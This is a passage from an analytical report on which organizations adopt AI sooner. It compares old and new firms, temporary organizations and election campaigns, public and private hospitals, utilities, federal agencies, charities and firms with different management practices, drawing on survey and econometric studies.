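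American data from before ChatGPT show a clearer disadvantage for old firms. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a Census Bureau survey sent to 850,000 firms. Among firms of similar size in the same state and detailed industry, the oldest were one to two percentage points less likely to use AI in 2017 than firms younger than their industry's median age. Only 5.8% of all firms used AI, so the gap was a sixth to a third of the average rate. Size made a bigger difference than age, since the largest 1% of firms in an industry were nearly nine points more likely to use AI than the smaller half.

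The two studies may disagree because the technology changed. In 2017, a firm counted as a user if it produced its goods or services with machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition or automated vehicles, all of which could mean changing its core. By late 2025, the most common use in the executive survey was generating text. Age may have become less of an obstacle once firms could start with a chatbot, as the theory of structural inertia would predict. But the change in technology may not be the whole explanation, because the studies also cover different countries and the American comparison by age did not adjust for the age of the firms' leaders.

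### What happens when old factories adopt AI

Old firms might also hold back because AI costs them more. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how productivity changed at US manufacturers that used AI for work such as scheduling production, checking quality and maintaining equipment. They expected a J-curve, in which productivity falls after adoption while a business reorganizes, then rises above its old level.

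The researchers found the initial fall in productivity with three methods, but its size varied greatly between them. In a 2021 survey, factories that scored one standard deviation higher on the researchers' index of AI use were about 1.3% less productive than others with similar staff, equipment and management. Following the same firms from 2012 to 2017 gave a fall of around 2%.

Because factories choose whether to adopt AI, the researchers' third method used managers' reports of whether a lack of AI skills was an obstacle. They assumed that AI skills affect productivity only by leading to more use of AI, and estimated that productivity fell by about 45%. This estimate reflects the roughly 3% of factories whose use of AI depended on having those skills. These factories were less digitized than average, so they may have been badly prepared. The estimate would also be too large if factories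 without an AI skills gap were less productive for some other reason. The evidence that there is an early loss is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

Productivity fell much more in factories at least 25 years old than in younger ones. The older factories accounted for most of the loss, and on some measures all of it. In the data that followed firms over time, AI's estimated effect on productivity was positive for brand-new firms and worsened as firms aged.

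The older factories seem to have lost productivity partly because they dropped practices that had worked. After adopting AI, they cut back on reviewing performance figures with frontline workers and on making sure that everyone knew the production targets. McElheran, Yang and colleagues calculate that losing such practices explains about a third of the older factories' productivity loss. This figure is rough because it relies on an experiment in Indian factories to estimate how much the practices affect productivity. But it illustrates Hannan and Freeman's argument, since these factories gave up tested routines before they had new ones that worked as well.

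Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still operating in 2021 had grown faster than other survivors in sales, employment and productivity. Older firms gained less. Because the comparison leaves out firms that closed, it can't show whether firms that tried AI in 2017 benefited overall.

None of this measures adoption speed directly. In the 2021 survey, older factories used somewhat less AI, but the difference was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. The losses give older manufacturers a sensible reason to delay, especially if they have seen a competitor struggle. They could also lower the adoption rate because factories that try AI and give it up drop out of the count.

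The data stop in 2021, so they don't cover generative AI. The results are more relevant to a firm that wants AI to run part of its operations than to one that wants a chatbot to draft emails, because the chatbot is unlikely to disrupt a production line.

### Firms built around AI

A startup can avoid having to reorganize by designing itself around AI from the beginning. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared such companies with other startups of the same industry and vintage. Their sample consists of companies that went through Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, between 2020 and 2024, and US startups that first raised venture capital in those years.

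The AI-native firms had 25% fewer staff. Engineers made up a 13% larger share of their workforce, while the shares of managers and of entry-level workers were each about 15% smaller. They also had less hierarchy, by about half a level of seniority. Investors valued the two groups similarly, from which Kim and Koning infer that each employee of an AI-native firm creates more value. Investors' enthusiasm for AI in those years could also have raised the valuations.

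The study compares startups with each other, so it can't show that young firms adopt AI sooner than old ones, but it suggests how much an established company might have to change to work the same way. A startup does this by hiring fewer managers and junior staff. A company with 2,000 employees would have to dismiss people, retrain them or wait for them to leave, and the managers carrying out the plan would be among those who stand to lose from it.

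Existing startups can change quickly too. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that startups whose work was most exposed to generative AI reduced their staff within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior and implementation roles. These startups also became more productive and grew faster. This too is a comparison among startups, and it measures exposure to AI rather than adoption. Still, six months is a short time to reorganize work, and young firms may have managed it partly because they lack settled routines.

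Being new matters less for paying for an AI tool, since new and older small businesses in the JPMorganChase data reached 10% adoption at about the same time. New firms may spread AI both by adopting it sooner and by displacing older firms, but displacement takes much longer than buying a subscription.

### Organizations that expect to close

Some organizations plan from the start to shut down. A construction consortium builds one bridge, and a film company often exists to make a single film. Temporary organizations have no old software and no long-serving managers, so they should have little inertia. But they have less time to recover the cost of a new system, and when they close, their staff leave with what they have learned.

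In *Inter-project learning* (2001), Andrea Prencipe and Fredrik Tell studied how six firms that work mainly in projects try to keep those lessons. Some relied on experienced people moving between projects. Others held meetings where teams discussed what had gone wrong, or wrote lessons down in manuals and databases. Prencipe and Tell argued that writing a lesson down is useful partly because it forces people to work out why something happened, so colleagues who only read the lesson learn less.

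A site team might spend three months learning to use AI to check deliveries against building plans, then leave a note that the tool works well except with handwritten delivery slips. The next team can read the note, but it won't have the first team's feel for which warnings to ignore. If the company splits the first team among five new sites, each site gets someone with that knowledge. If the first team is made up of contractors who leave, the company keeps only the note.

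An early loss of productivity also does more damage to an organization with little time than to a permanent company, for which the delay hardly matters. Suppose the system that costs $5,000 to set up slows people down at first, costing $2,000 a month for three months, before it starts saving $10,000 a month. An organization that disbands after four months will have lost $11,000 and saved $10,000, so adopting the system was a mistake. With one more month, it would have been $9,000 ahead.

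Construction firms use AI less than most. McElheran, Li and colleagues found that about 4% of those in the United States used it in 2017. In the UK part of the executive survey, the employment-weighted rate was 63% for construction and 71% for the whole economy. Project work doesn't explain the gap, because the highest rate in the same survey, 87%, was in professional and scientific services, and law firms, consultants and architects also work from project to project. They do more of that work at desks, where generative AI is most useful.

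These rates are for construction firms, many of which last for decades, not for the projects they run. A test of temporary organizations would need adoption rates for individual projects.

In film, occupations outlast production companies. Beth Bechky, who worked on film sets for a study she published in 2006, found that crews of near-strangers could coordinate quickly because everyone knew what a gaffer (the head electrician) or a grip does. An editor who learns an AI tool on one film can bring it to the next, so a production company may have experienced AI users on its first day. Lasting institutions can also slow adoption in a temporary organization. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI, and it applied to films whose production companies did not yet exist.

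### AI ads in the 2026 midterm elections

Election campaigns are a stronger test than construction because most of them shut down soon after a fixed date. They seem to have adopted AI extremely fast. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

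The multiple of 3,000 is less impressive than it sounds because it implies a 2024 figure of under about $62,000. That is tiny for a presidential election year, so almost any serious spending in 2026 would have produced a huge multiple. The 2024 figure may also be too low, since people were less used to looking for AI in ads.

The $187 million also mostly measures how widely campaigns showed the ads, because they spent it on promotion rather than on AI. An earlier count in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) found at least 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by September 4, with just under $80 million spent promoting them, or about half a million dollars per ad. One rich campaign with a single AI ad could therefore add more to the total than dozens of local campaigns that use AI every day.

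The number of ads is closer to a measure of adoption. The Wesleyan researchers had found 33 by May and 220 by mid-October (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because campaigns advertise more as an election approaches. The researchers find the ads through disclaimers, news reports, an ad-tracking company and their own viewing, and describe the count as an underestimate. By September, 69% of the ads they had found carried no disclaimer.

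Campaigns also use AI for work less visible than ads. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) describes campaigns that use it to draft text, answer volunteers' questions and sort lists of donors. The Wesleyan count would miss a campaign that did all of this every day but filmed its ads in the usual way. It would also include a campaign that made a single AI video, even though one video isn't regular use.

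Even with these problems, the figures show that campaigns used AI despite their short lives. The payback example suggests they did so because the benefit arrives as soon as an ad runs. *AI Is Reshaping Political Ads* (Bonn, 2026) describes AI-generated ads as cheaper than ordinary ones, and a campaign can make one without connecting any software to its records. Campaigns would have found a system much less attractive if it took six months to pay for itself, or if it saved money only after staff had spent the summer learning to use it.

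### Did lasting organizations hold the expertise?

Campaigns close, but many of the people and firms that work for them carry on. *Taking Our Country Back* (2012), by the communication scholar Daniel Kreiss, traces what happened to the staff of Howard Dean's campaign for the 2004 Democratic presidential nomination. Dean lost, but former staffers founded Blue State Digital, a firm that provided the online tools for Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. Dean himself became chair of the Democratic National Committee, which built a shared national database of voters. Obama's campaign started in 2007, but much of its technology and know-how came from this earlier work.

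In *Prototype Politics* (2016), Kreiss extended the argument to both parties. Between 2004 and 2012, Democratic presidential campaigns hired far more technology staff than Republican ones, and more of their staff went on to found political technology firms. A party that lost an election could therefore be better prepared for the next one if its staff stayed in politics.

Campaigns may have started using AI through consultants, much as early business users of computing relied on service bureaus. More than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. A consultant who works for six candidates has to learn to make an AI ad only once, and can use the skill again in 2028. On this view, the adopter is the consulting firm, which the campaign hires for a few months.

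The split between the parties doesn't fit this account very well. Accumulated expertise should have put Democrats ahead in using AI, because they had a long advantage in campaign technology. But Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups sponsored 80% of the AI ads in the Wesleyan count to September, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11%. Republicans may have caught up since 2012, and Democrats may use AI more in ways the public can't see. But the simplest explanation is that AI ads take little expertise to make and Republicans were more willing to run them.

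The evidence gives lasting parties little reason to be more cautious than campaigns about using AI, even though they have a reputation to protect in later elections. In an experiment with 4,451 Americans in June 2024, Jungherr and colleagues found that people who learned that a party had used AI deceptively did not think significantly less of that party.

The totals also combine candidates' campaigns with outside groups, some of which operate for many years, so we can't tell from them how many of the adopters were temporary or whether a lasting organization made the ads. Researchers could find out by recording which firm produced each ad. If consultants supplied the expertise, campaigns that shared a consultant should have started using AI at about the same time, and new campaigns without experienced consultants should have started later. The choice of consultant should have made little difference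 if the tools were easy to use.

### Age, expected lifetime and continuity of staff

Permanence combines at least three traits, and an organization can have any one of them without the others:

| Organization | Age | Expected remaining life | Continuity of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family building firm whose owner will retire next year without a successor | Old | Short | High |
| Hospital that opened last month | New | Long | Too early to know |
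| Senate campaign run by veteran consultants | New | Short | High across campaigns |
| Century-old hotel where most staff leave within a year | Old | Long | Low |

The payback calculation depends on how long the organization is expected to last. Structural inertia depends more on its age, because routines and old systems take time to build up. Staff continuity can speed adoption or slow it, since people who stay remember what they learned about AI but may also resist it to protect their careers. The family firm and the hotel are both old, but the firm has little time left to recover a large investment, while the hotel has plenty of time but keeps losing the people it trains.

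The studies of firm age described above measure only how long a firm has existed, which is a poor substitute for the other two traits. A 60-year-old company may be about to close, and a two-year-old one may have managers who have worked together for 20 years. A startup's owner may also bring experience from an earlier firm. In McElheran, Li and colleagues' data on firms up to five years old, 43.8% of the main owners of AI-using firms had owned a business before, compared with 41.2% of those at other firms.

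Older directors may also slow adoption, either because they are less interested in AI or because they expect to retire before a large project pays off. The executive survey can help separate these explanations because it also measured executives' own AI use, which costs almost nothing and needs no payback period. After adjusting for other differences, executives at firms whose directors were ten years older used AI for about 18 minutes less a week (the British average was 1.4 hours). A short time horizon can't easily explain that gap, so habit or lack of interest seems more likely.

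Better measures of permanence are often available. The end date of a grant, contract or lease gives a rough idea of how long an organization expects to last, and payroll records show how long its staff stay. A researcher could compare charities that have one year of funding left with similar charities that have five. If payback time matters, the two groups should be about equally likely to use a chatbot, but the charities with five years of funding should be much more likely to pay for a system that takes a year to set up.

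## Are public bodies, charities and hospitals slower than firms?

Many long-lived organizations are public bodies, hospitals or charities, which have a reputation for adopting technology late. A tax office, unlike a shop, won't lose customers to a competitor if it ignores a cheaper method. But a public body may find it easier to buy something its engineers want, because it has no shareholders asking about profit. The evidence suggests that government-owned organizations adopt technology modestly later than others of similar size doing similar work, but not that for-profit organizations are generally faster.

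### Willingness and opportunity in electric utilities

The most careful test comes from American electric utilities, which do much the same work whoever owns them and were nearly all local monopolies. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Rose and Joskow (1990) studied how soon 144 utilities first built a generating unit with higher steam pressure, which got more electricity out of the same fuel. Investors owned 70% of the utilities, governments (mostly cities) owned 17%, and the rest were cooperatives.

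The fuel savings were only about 2 to 5%, too little to justify scrapping a working plant, so a utility could adopt the new design only when it needed another unit. In Rose and Joskow's example, a utility with 1,000 megawatts of capacity and 10% annual growth needs a new 100-megawatt unit next year. A utility with 100 megawatts may not need a new unit for ten years. Even if both choose the new design at the first chance, the larger utility adopts it years earlier. Anyone who looked only at adoption dates would wrongly conclude that the larger utility was more willing to innovate.

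Rose and Joskow therefore also used the occasions when a utility built a unit of the old design, since these show that it had a chance to adopt and didn't take it. For a year in which a utility builds, their model gives the odds that it chooses the new design as

odds = *tᵃ* × *eᵇ*,

where *t* is the time since the technology became available, *a* is how steeply the odds rise with time, and *b* adds up the effects of the utility's size, fuel costs and ownership. In the 1988 draft, *a* is about 4.4. Government ownership lowers *b* by 1.06 and cooperative ownership lowers it by 1.25. A government-owned utility therefore had about 35% of the odds of an investor-owned one with the same size and fuel costs, and a cooperative had 29%. In terms of time, if the investor-owned utility reached even odds after 15 years, the government-owned one would reach them after about 19 and the cooperative after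 about 20.

When Rose and Joskow ignored building opportunities, the ownership effects were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the effect of size was about twice as large. The exact delay is uncertain. In their draft, Rose and Joskow say that conventional methods understate ownership effects by two to four times, but in the published abstract they say by up to a factor of two.

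The ownership effect may partly reflect expertise. In the 1980s, 73% of investor-owned utilities belonged to the industry's research institute, compared with 37% of municipal utilities and 32% of cooperatives. Municipal utilities may have been slower because they knew less about the technology, as absorptive capacity theory would predict, rather than because they had no shareholders.

Rose and Joskow also studied a riskier design with even higher pressure, which only 39 utilities adopted. They found no clear effect of ownership on its adoption, but may have missed one because there were so few adopters. In the 1970s these units proved unreliable and expensive to maintain, which eliminated much or all of the expected saving. Utilities that had held back were better off, whether they had foreseen the problems or were just slow.

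Chances to adopt AI can be irregular. A county that replaces its records software every eight years may have to wait for the next replacement to get a system with AI built in, so two equally willing counties could adopt years apart. The AI studies below don't correct for this.

### Hospitals

Hospitals allow the best comparison of AI adoption across types of owner, because the American Hospital Association sends the same questionnaire to government-owned, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. The questionnaire has separate questions on generative AI and on predictive AI, which estimates risks such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), from the US government's health technology office, gives unadjusted rates for 2024. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than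 predictive AI at US hospitals*, used answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025 and adjusted for size, location, finances, ownership, membership of a multi-hospital system and electronic health record supplier.

| Comparison | Raw gap, predictive AI, 2024 (ONC) | Adjusted gap, predictive AI, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) | Adjusted gap, generative AI, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
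| System members over independents | 49 points | 24 points | 16 points |
| Large over small | 37 points | 14 points | 9 points |
| Urban over rural | 25 points | None | None |
| Nonprofit over government-owned | 36 points | 8 points | 5 points |
| For-profit over government-owned | 25 points | Not significant | Not significant |

The gaps shrink partly because of the adjustments and partly because the 2024 rates count only AI connected to a hospital's electronic records, while the 2025 rates count any AI. Still, the small adjusted gaps suggest that much of the apparent disadvantage of government ownership comes from other traits. For example, government-owned hospitals are probably more often small and independent.

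Rural location made no difference after adjustment. Critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly far from any other hospital, were still 8 points less likely to use predictive AI. Their 3-point gap in generative AI use was not statistically significant. Rural hospitals seem to lag mainly because of their size, finances, independence and software.

Belonging to a hospital system had one of the largest effects on adoption. A system can choose a product once and install it in 20 hospitals, whereas independent hospitals each have to choose their own. The survey may exaggerate this advantage, because in 2024 it in effect asked whether "your hospital or health system" used generative AI. A hospital could therefore answer yes even if only another hospital in its system used it.

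The supplier of a hospital's records software mattered about as much. Hospitals using Epic, the market leader, were about 20 points more likely to use either kind of AI than hospitals using other suppliers. The fifth of hospitals with the highest operating margins in 2023 were 11 points more likely than the others to use generative AI in 2025. This is better evidence that slack matters than the studies of firms provide, because the margins preceded the AI use, although profitable hospitals may also have better managers.

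Teaching hospitals adopted generative AI early, but mostly for reasons other than teaching. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 54% of major teaching hospitals used generative AI connected to their electronic health records in 2024, compared with 26% of non-teaching hospitals. After adjustment, major teaching hospitals were only about 10 percentage points more likely to use it or plan to within a year.

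Ownership made a much bigger difference for one popular tool, software that listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical notes. In *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, Yang and Graetz (2026) found that by June 2025, after adjustment for size, finances and other traits, the adoption rate was 70% for nonprofit hospitals, 45% for government-owned ones and 29% for for-profit ones. Teaching status made no difference. All the hospitals they compared used Epic, so the records supplier can't explain the differences.

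But Yang and Graetz counted a hospital as an adopter if its health system had adopted the software or was installing it, so one decision by a large nonprofit system could add dozens of adopters. They did not adjust for system membership, and the 25-point gap in adoption between nonprofit and government-owned hospitals may exist mostly because fewer government-owned hospitals belong to such systems.

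In 2024, only 7% of for-profit hospitals used generative AI connected to their records, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the profit motive speeds adoption. But 51% planned to start within a year, and Richwine and colleagues found no significant difference in generative AI use between for-profit and government-owned hospitals by 2025. Large chains probably own many for-profit hospitals and make the decision for all of them, which would produce a low rate followed by a sudden jump. Among hospitals that used AI, though, for-profit ones used it for about four fewer of 16 possible purposes.

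### Government agencies

Most US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year for the White House Office of Management and Budget. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the list grew from 1,757 uses in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025. Only about half of the 2025 uses were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

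A doubling of the list doesn't mean that twice as many agencies use AI, or that agencies use it twice as much. NASA alone reported 425 uses, an increase of about 2,260%, according to the news site FedScoop. That implies about 18 uses the year before, so NASA accounts for more than a fifth of the list's growth. A Brookings Institution researcher told FedScoop that better reporting probably explains some of the rest.

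The list also leaves out much everyday use. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial products in consolidated entries, and the Department of Defense is exempt. An agency whose 50,000 employees all use the same purchased chatbot could therefore add fewer entries than one with ten small experiments.

The number of agencies that report any use is closer to an adoption rate. In 2023, 13 large and eight midsize agencies reported uses, but no small ones did, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. By 2025, 13 large, 17 midsize and 11 small agencies did. Larger agencies adopted AI first, as larger firms did, though this may again be partly because they have more departments.

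Private firms can skip several steps that agencies must take before using a new AI system:

- Procurement: an agency usually has to write down its requirements and let suppliers compete. A losing bidder can challenge the result, which can hold up the contract for months.
- Security approval: officials review how the system protects government data, and one of them formally accepts the remaining risk. A supplier that has never sold to the government may first have to change its product.
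- Legal duties: FedScoop notes that "high-impact" uses must meet minimum standards for managing risk. An agency that used AI to help decide disability claims would have to test it first and give people a way to appeal.

Suppose these steps take eight, six and four months. If the agency does them one after another, it starts using the system 18 months after deciding to buy it. A firm that decides the same day and needs two months starts 16 months earlier. The gap in adoption rates would eventually close, as with small firms that trail large ones by a fixed time. The agency may trail in depth of use for longer, because if each new product takes it 18 months, it will always be using older AI than the firm.

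A lack of expertise can make each step slower. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined four agencies' AI purchases in *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026). Some officials had trouble reaching technical experts, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). GAO also found that agencies should do more to share what they learn. Without that sharing, one agency may spend months solving a contract problem that another has already solved.

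Federal agencies' reported uses of generative AI increased ninefold from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), although agencies told GAO that they found it hard to comply with federal policies while keeping up with the technology. GAO chose agencies that already reported using generative AI, so the increase doesn't show how quickly a typical agency started using it.

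### Charities and other mission-driven organizations

The evidence on charities is much thinner. Ali, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations*, interviewed 15 AI and technology leaders between March and May 2025. Eleven worked on the environment, three on humanitarian aid and one on development. Most were at large international organizations, and the researchers recruited them through their existing network of partner organizations. Staff at a local food bank with no technology team might give very different answers.

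Nine of the 15 described using AI for office work such as summarizing documents and drafting reports. Uses closer to the organization's mission, such as identifying animals in wildlife photographs, were less common and mostly still on trial. Staff often used ChatGPT every day while their organization had no system for choosing, checking or maintaining AI tools, which means such a charity has already adopted AI even if its managers think they are still deciding whether to.

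Trials stalled partly because organizations lacked technical staff. Some organizations couldn't match private-sector salaries, and one interviewee described struggling to attract qualified AI engineers. People without technical training then had to judge suppliers' claims, and nobody was available to maintain a successful trial.

The study's discussion of outside funding draws mostly on earlier research. Donors often prefer charities with low overheads, so a charity may find it easier to raise $100,000 for forest patrols than for a database that would make the patrols more effective. Funding also tends to be short-term, which makes it hard to plan for software that takes years to bring benefits. Interviewees added that organizations built many of their data systems to satisfy donors' reporting rules. A charity that has run ten projects for ten donors may therefore have ten sets of records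 that no AI tool can easily combine.

The interviews don't show that charities are slower than firms, because the researchers interviewed nobody at a comparable firm and didn't record when each organization adopted AI. Many firms also have messy data and unfinished trials.

### Weak capacity or deliberate caution?

Some of the organizations that Ali and colleagues studied could have used a tool but chose not to. One interviewee rejected ChatGPT because it isn't open source. Another avoided using AI for recruitment or personal data because of concerns about bias and privacy. A third preferred Microsoft's Copilot because it kept data inside the organization's own system. Having more engineers would not necessarily have changed these decisions.

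Waiting can be the right choice when mistakes are expensive. Suppose an AI tool would save $10,000 a month but has a 20% chance of a serious fault, which a six-month test would reveal. Waiting for the test would forgo $60,000 in savings. If the fault would cost a retailer $50,000, the test avoids an expected loss of only $10,000, so the retailer should skip the test. If the fault would cost a hospital $1 million in harm to patients, the test avoids an expected loss of $200,000, so the hospital should wait.

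Accountability is another reason for caution. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people with experience of medicine, law, journalism, and public health and welfare. One public-sector interviewee said that officials can usually give a reason for a human mistake, such as carelessness, but find an algorithm's mistake harder to explain.

The hospital surveys contain the best evidence for telling caution from weak capacity. Everson and colleagues asked hospitals that used predictive AI whether they checked most or all of it for accuracy, checked it for bias, and monitored it after installation:

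| Checks carried out | Used generative AI in 2024 | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

More than half of the hospitals that did no checks had no plans to adopt soon, so this group probably includes many with weak capacity. Hospitals that did all three checks were less likely to be using generative AI than those that did one, but about 80% of both groups used it or planned to within a year. Among hospitals that had started or planned to within a year, those with three checks were still 12 percentage points less likely to have started, after adjustment for other differences. The most careful hospitals seem to have delayed adoption by about a year rather than fallen behind permanently, though the survey can't show that the checks caused the delay.

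Forecasters can look for similar signs elsewhere:

| Cause of delay | Typical sign | What would shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Weak capacity | No plans, or trials that nobody maintains | Technical staff, money or outside help |
| Deliberate caution | Early use for low-risk work, with later dates for risky work | Good results from other users |
| Legal duty | Similar delays at well-staffed and poorly staffed bodies under the same rule | Faster approvals or a change in the rule |
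| Refusal on principle | Rejection of particular products or uses | A product that meets the objection |

An organization can have more than one of these problems. An agency may be legally required to test its AI but have no one who knows how, so a test that should take three months takes a year. The extra nine months are due to the lack of expertise, not the law.

### Public bodies that adopted early

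Public bodies have sometimes been ahead of firms. The US Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, in 1951, when almost no private company had one. The US Postal Service was using software to read handwritten addresses by the late 1990s. Both organizations had so much repetitive work that even an expensive machine could pay for itself.

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national hospital system, developed electronic health records decades before most private hospitals had them. By Brookings' count, it now lists 166 uses of AI for health and medicine. The hospital surveys leave out federal hospitals, so they miss the department, one of the public bodies most likely to adopt early. Their "government-owned" group consists of state, county and city hospitals.

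Ali and colleagues also mention Project Jetson, in which the UN refugee agency used data from many sources to predict how many people in Somalia would have to leave their homes. The agency had a strong reason to try it, because earlier warning gives aid workers more time to prepare. Public bodies could still be slower on average, but early adoption by a few large ones with unusual needs suggests that public ownership alone doesn't prevent an organization from adopting early.

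### Why the sectors can't be ranked

Surveys show much higher AI use among hospitals than firms, but the figures are not directly comparable. Richwine and colleagues found that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025, while the Census Bureau's survey found that 18% of firms did around the end of that year. Most firms are tiny, while hospitals are large employers. The firm survey asked about the previous two weeks, and the hospital survey asked about current use and named several kinds of AI. The hospital survey also counted older statistical formulas, such as one that estimates an intensive care patient's risk of death. A firm that used a similar formula to predict late payments might not think of it as AI.

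Federal agencies report how many AI projects they have, which can't be converted into a percentage of organizations using AI, and 15 interviews with charities can't provide an adoption rate. A forecaster who needs a figure for the effect of ownership should take it from comparisons within one sector. For example, a forecaster would predict that a government-owned hospital is about 5 percentage points less likely to use generative AI than a similar nonprofit one. The predicted gap would be considerably larger if the forecaster knew nothing about the hospital's size, finances, software or system membership.

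A better comparison would follow similar purchases at public and private organizations, such as the same scheduling software at county clinics and private ones. Researchers could record when staff first proposed the software, when managers agreed, when the contract and security approval came through, and when regular use began. They could then separate the time managers took to decide from any procurement delays afterward.

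## Does the way an organization is managed matter?

Organizations of the same size, age and ownership can be run differently. One county hospital might review waiting times every week and let a ward try its own fix, while another might check them once a year and send every proposal to the chief executive. In surveys, organizations with more structured management use AI more. The link is modest after adjusting for other traits, and management may be only part of the cause.

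### Why management could be a complement

Two investments are complements if having one makes the other worth more. Suppose a delivery company can rent an AI system that predicts how many parcels each depot will handle. If depot managers already work with targets and weekly figures, they adjust staffing to the forecasts, and the system saves $90,000 a year. If nobody tracks the depots, most forecasts go unread and the system saves $20,000. If the rent starts at $100,000 a year and halves every year, a company that tracks its depots should adopt after one year and a company that doesn't should adopt after three, even though both can afford the system and understand it.

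Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002) that large US firms that invested more in computers also tended to employ more skilled workers and to give teams and individuals more say over their work. Computer investment was associated with higher productivity mainly in firms that also did both of these things. One reason may be that computers produce more information than a few people at the top can use, so firms benefit from letting skilled people close to the work act on it.

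Comparing firms in different countries is harder, because laws, wages and customers differ too. In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nick Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen avoided this problem by studying US-owned firms in Europe. In an account for IESE Business School, one of the researchers reports that US multinationals got twice the productivity return on information technology that domestic firms got in the same industries and countries. The researchers traced most of the advantage to how US firms handled promotion, rewards, hiring and poor performance. Establishments also began to get more out of their computers after US companies took them over, so the advantage doesn't seem to come only from US companies choosing better sites.

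Police departments show the same pattern. Silicon Continent's *What explains heterogeneity in AI adoption?* cites a study by Luis Garicano and Paul Heaton that covered nearly all US police departments. They found that computers alone were not associated with less crime or more solved cases. Departments did better when they combined computers with practices such as regular meetings at which commanders had to account for their crime figures.

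These studies mostly measure what organizations gained from a technology rather than when they adopted it. Managers who expect a bigger gain will probably adopt sooner, but that needs to be tested separately.

### Management in 2020 and AI use in 2023

Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *More than just plug and play*, ran such a test with the UK's official Management and Expectations Survey, which covers private firms with at least ten employees outside farming and finance. They gave each firm a management score between 0 and 1 based on 16 questions in the 2020 round. Firms scored higher if they looked for lasting fixes to problems, tracked more performance measures, set clear targets and promoted people on merit. The 2023 round asked about AI for the first time, and a firm counted as an adopter if it used AI in its processes or methods, excluding trials.

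Of the 7,525 firms that answered, 8.6% used AI and half said it did not apply to their business. Coyle and colleagues left that half out of their main comparison, along with firms that were still testing AI or did not know. After they also removed firms with incomplete answers, 1,292 remained, about a third of them AI users. The main result therefore concerns firms that already saw a possible use for AI.

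Among firms of similar size, age, industry, region and productivity, those with a management score 0.1 higher were 2.6 percentage points more likely to use AI (the average score was 0.59). The researchers also matched firms in the top half of the scores with similar firms in the bottom half. About 27.5% of the lower-scoring firms used AI, and the share was an estimated 5 to 10 percentage points higher among the higher-scoring firms, depending on the matching method. Only two of the four methods gave a statistically significant result at the 5% level.

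An effect of this size is useful for comparing groups but not for identifying individual adopters. AI users scored 0.61 on average and non-users 0.59. The whole model, including size and industry, explained only about 2% of the variation in which firms used AI.

Factors that predict AI adoption in one country may not predict it in another. In the same data, 41% of AI users did research, compared with 46% of non-users. Among US public companies, however, earlier research spending was associated with greater adoption of ChatGPT Enterprise.

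### Is the link special to AI?

Coyle and colleagues repeated the analysis for four other technologies to check whether well-managed firms are simply better at everything, including buying new technology. Management scores did not predict the use of robots, specialized software or specialized equipment. They predicted the use of cloud computing, but less than half as strongly as the use of AI. The researchers take this as a sign that AI makes particular demands on management.

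The result depends heavily on which firms they compared. In an appendix, they also counted firms that called a technology "not applicable" as non-users:

| Technology | Share using it, among firms that found it applicable | Effect of a score 0.1 higher, same firms | Share using it, with "not applicable" firms included | Effect of a score 0.1 higher, same firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32% | 2.6 points | 11% | 2.1 points |
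| Cloud computing | 93% | 1.2 points | 84% | 3.0 points |
| Specialized software | 93% | None | 79% | 3.0 points |
| Specialized equipment | 89% | None | 55% | 1.6 points |
| Robots | 40% | None | 10% | 0.7 points |

"None" means a small estimate that was not statistically significant, and the shares are approximate because they come from the survey's overall counts. In the narrower group, 93% of firms already used specialized software, so there was little variation for management to explain. In the wider group, a management score 0.1 higher was associated with roughly 20% higher odds of using either AI or specialized software, but only 7 or 8% higher odds of using robots or specialized equipment. Management seems to predict the use of digital tools in general, not just AI, better than it predicts the use of machines.

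Neither group is clearly the right one. A law firm that calls robots "not applicable" is probably correct, and including it blurs the comparison. But a firm that said the same about AI in 2023 may not have looked for a use, possibly because of weak management. Many British businesses that considered AI irrelevant in 2025 no longer did a year later. For AI, the wider group is probably more useful to forecasters, because they don't usually know which firms see a use for it.

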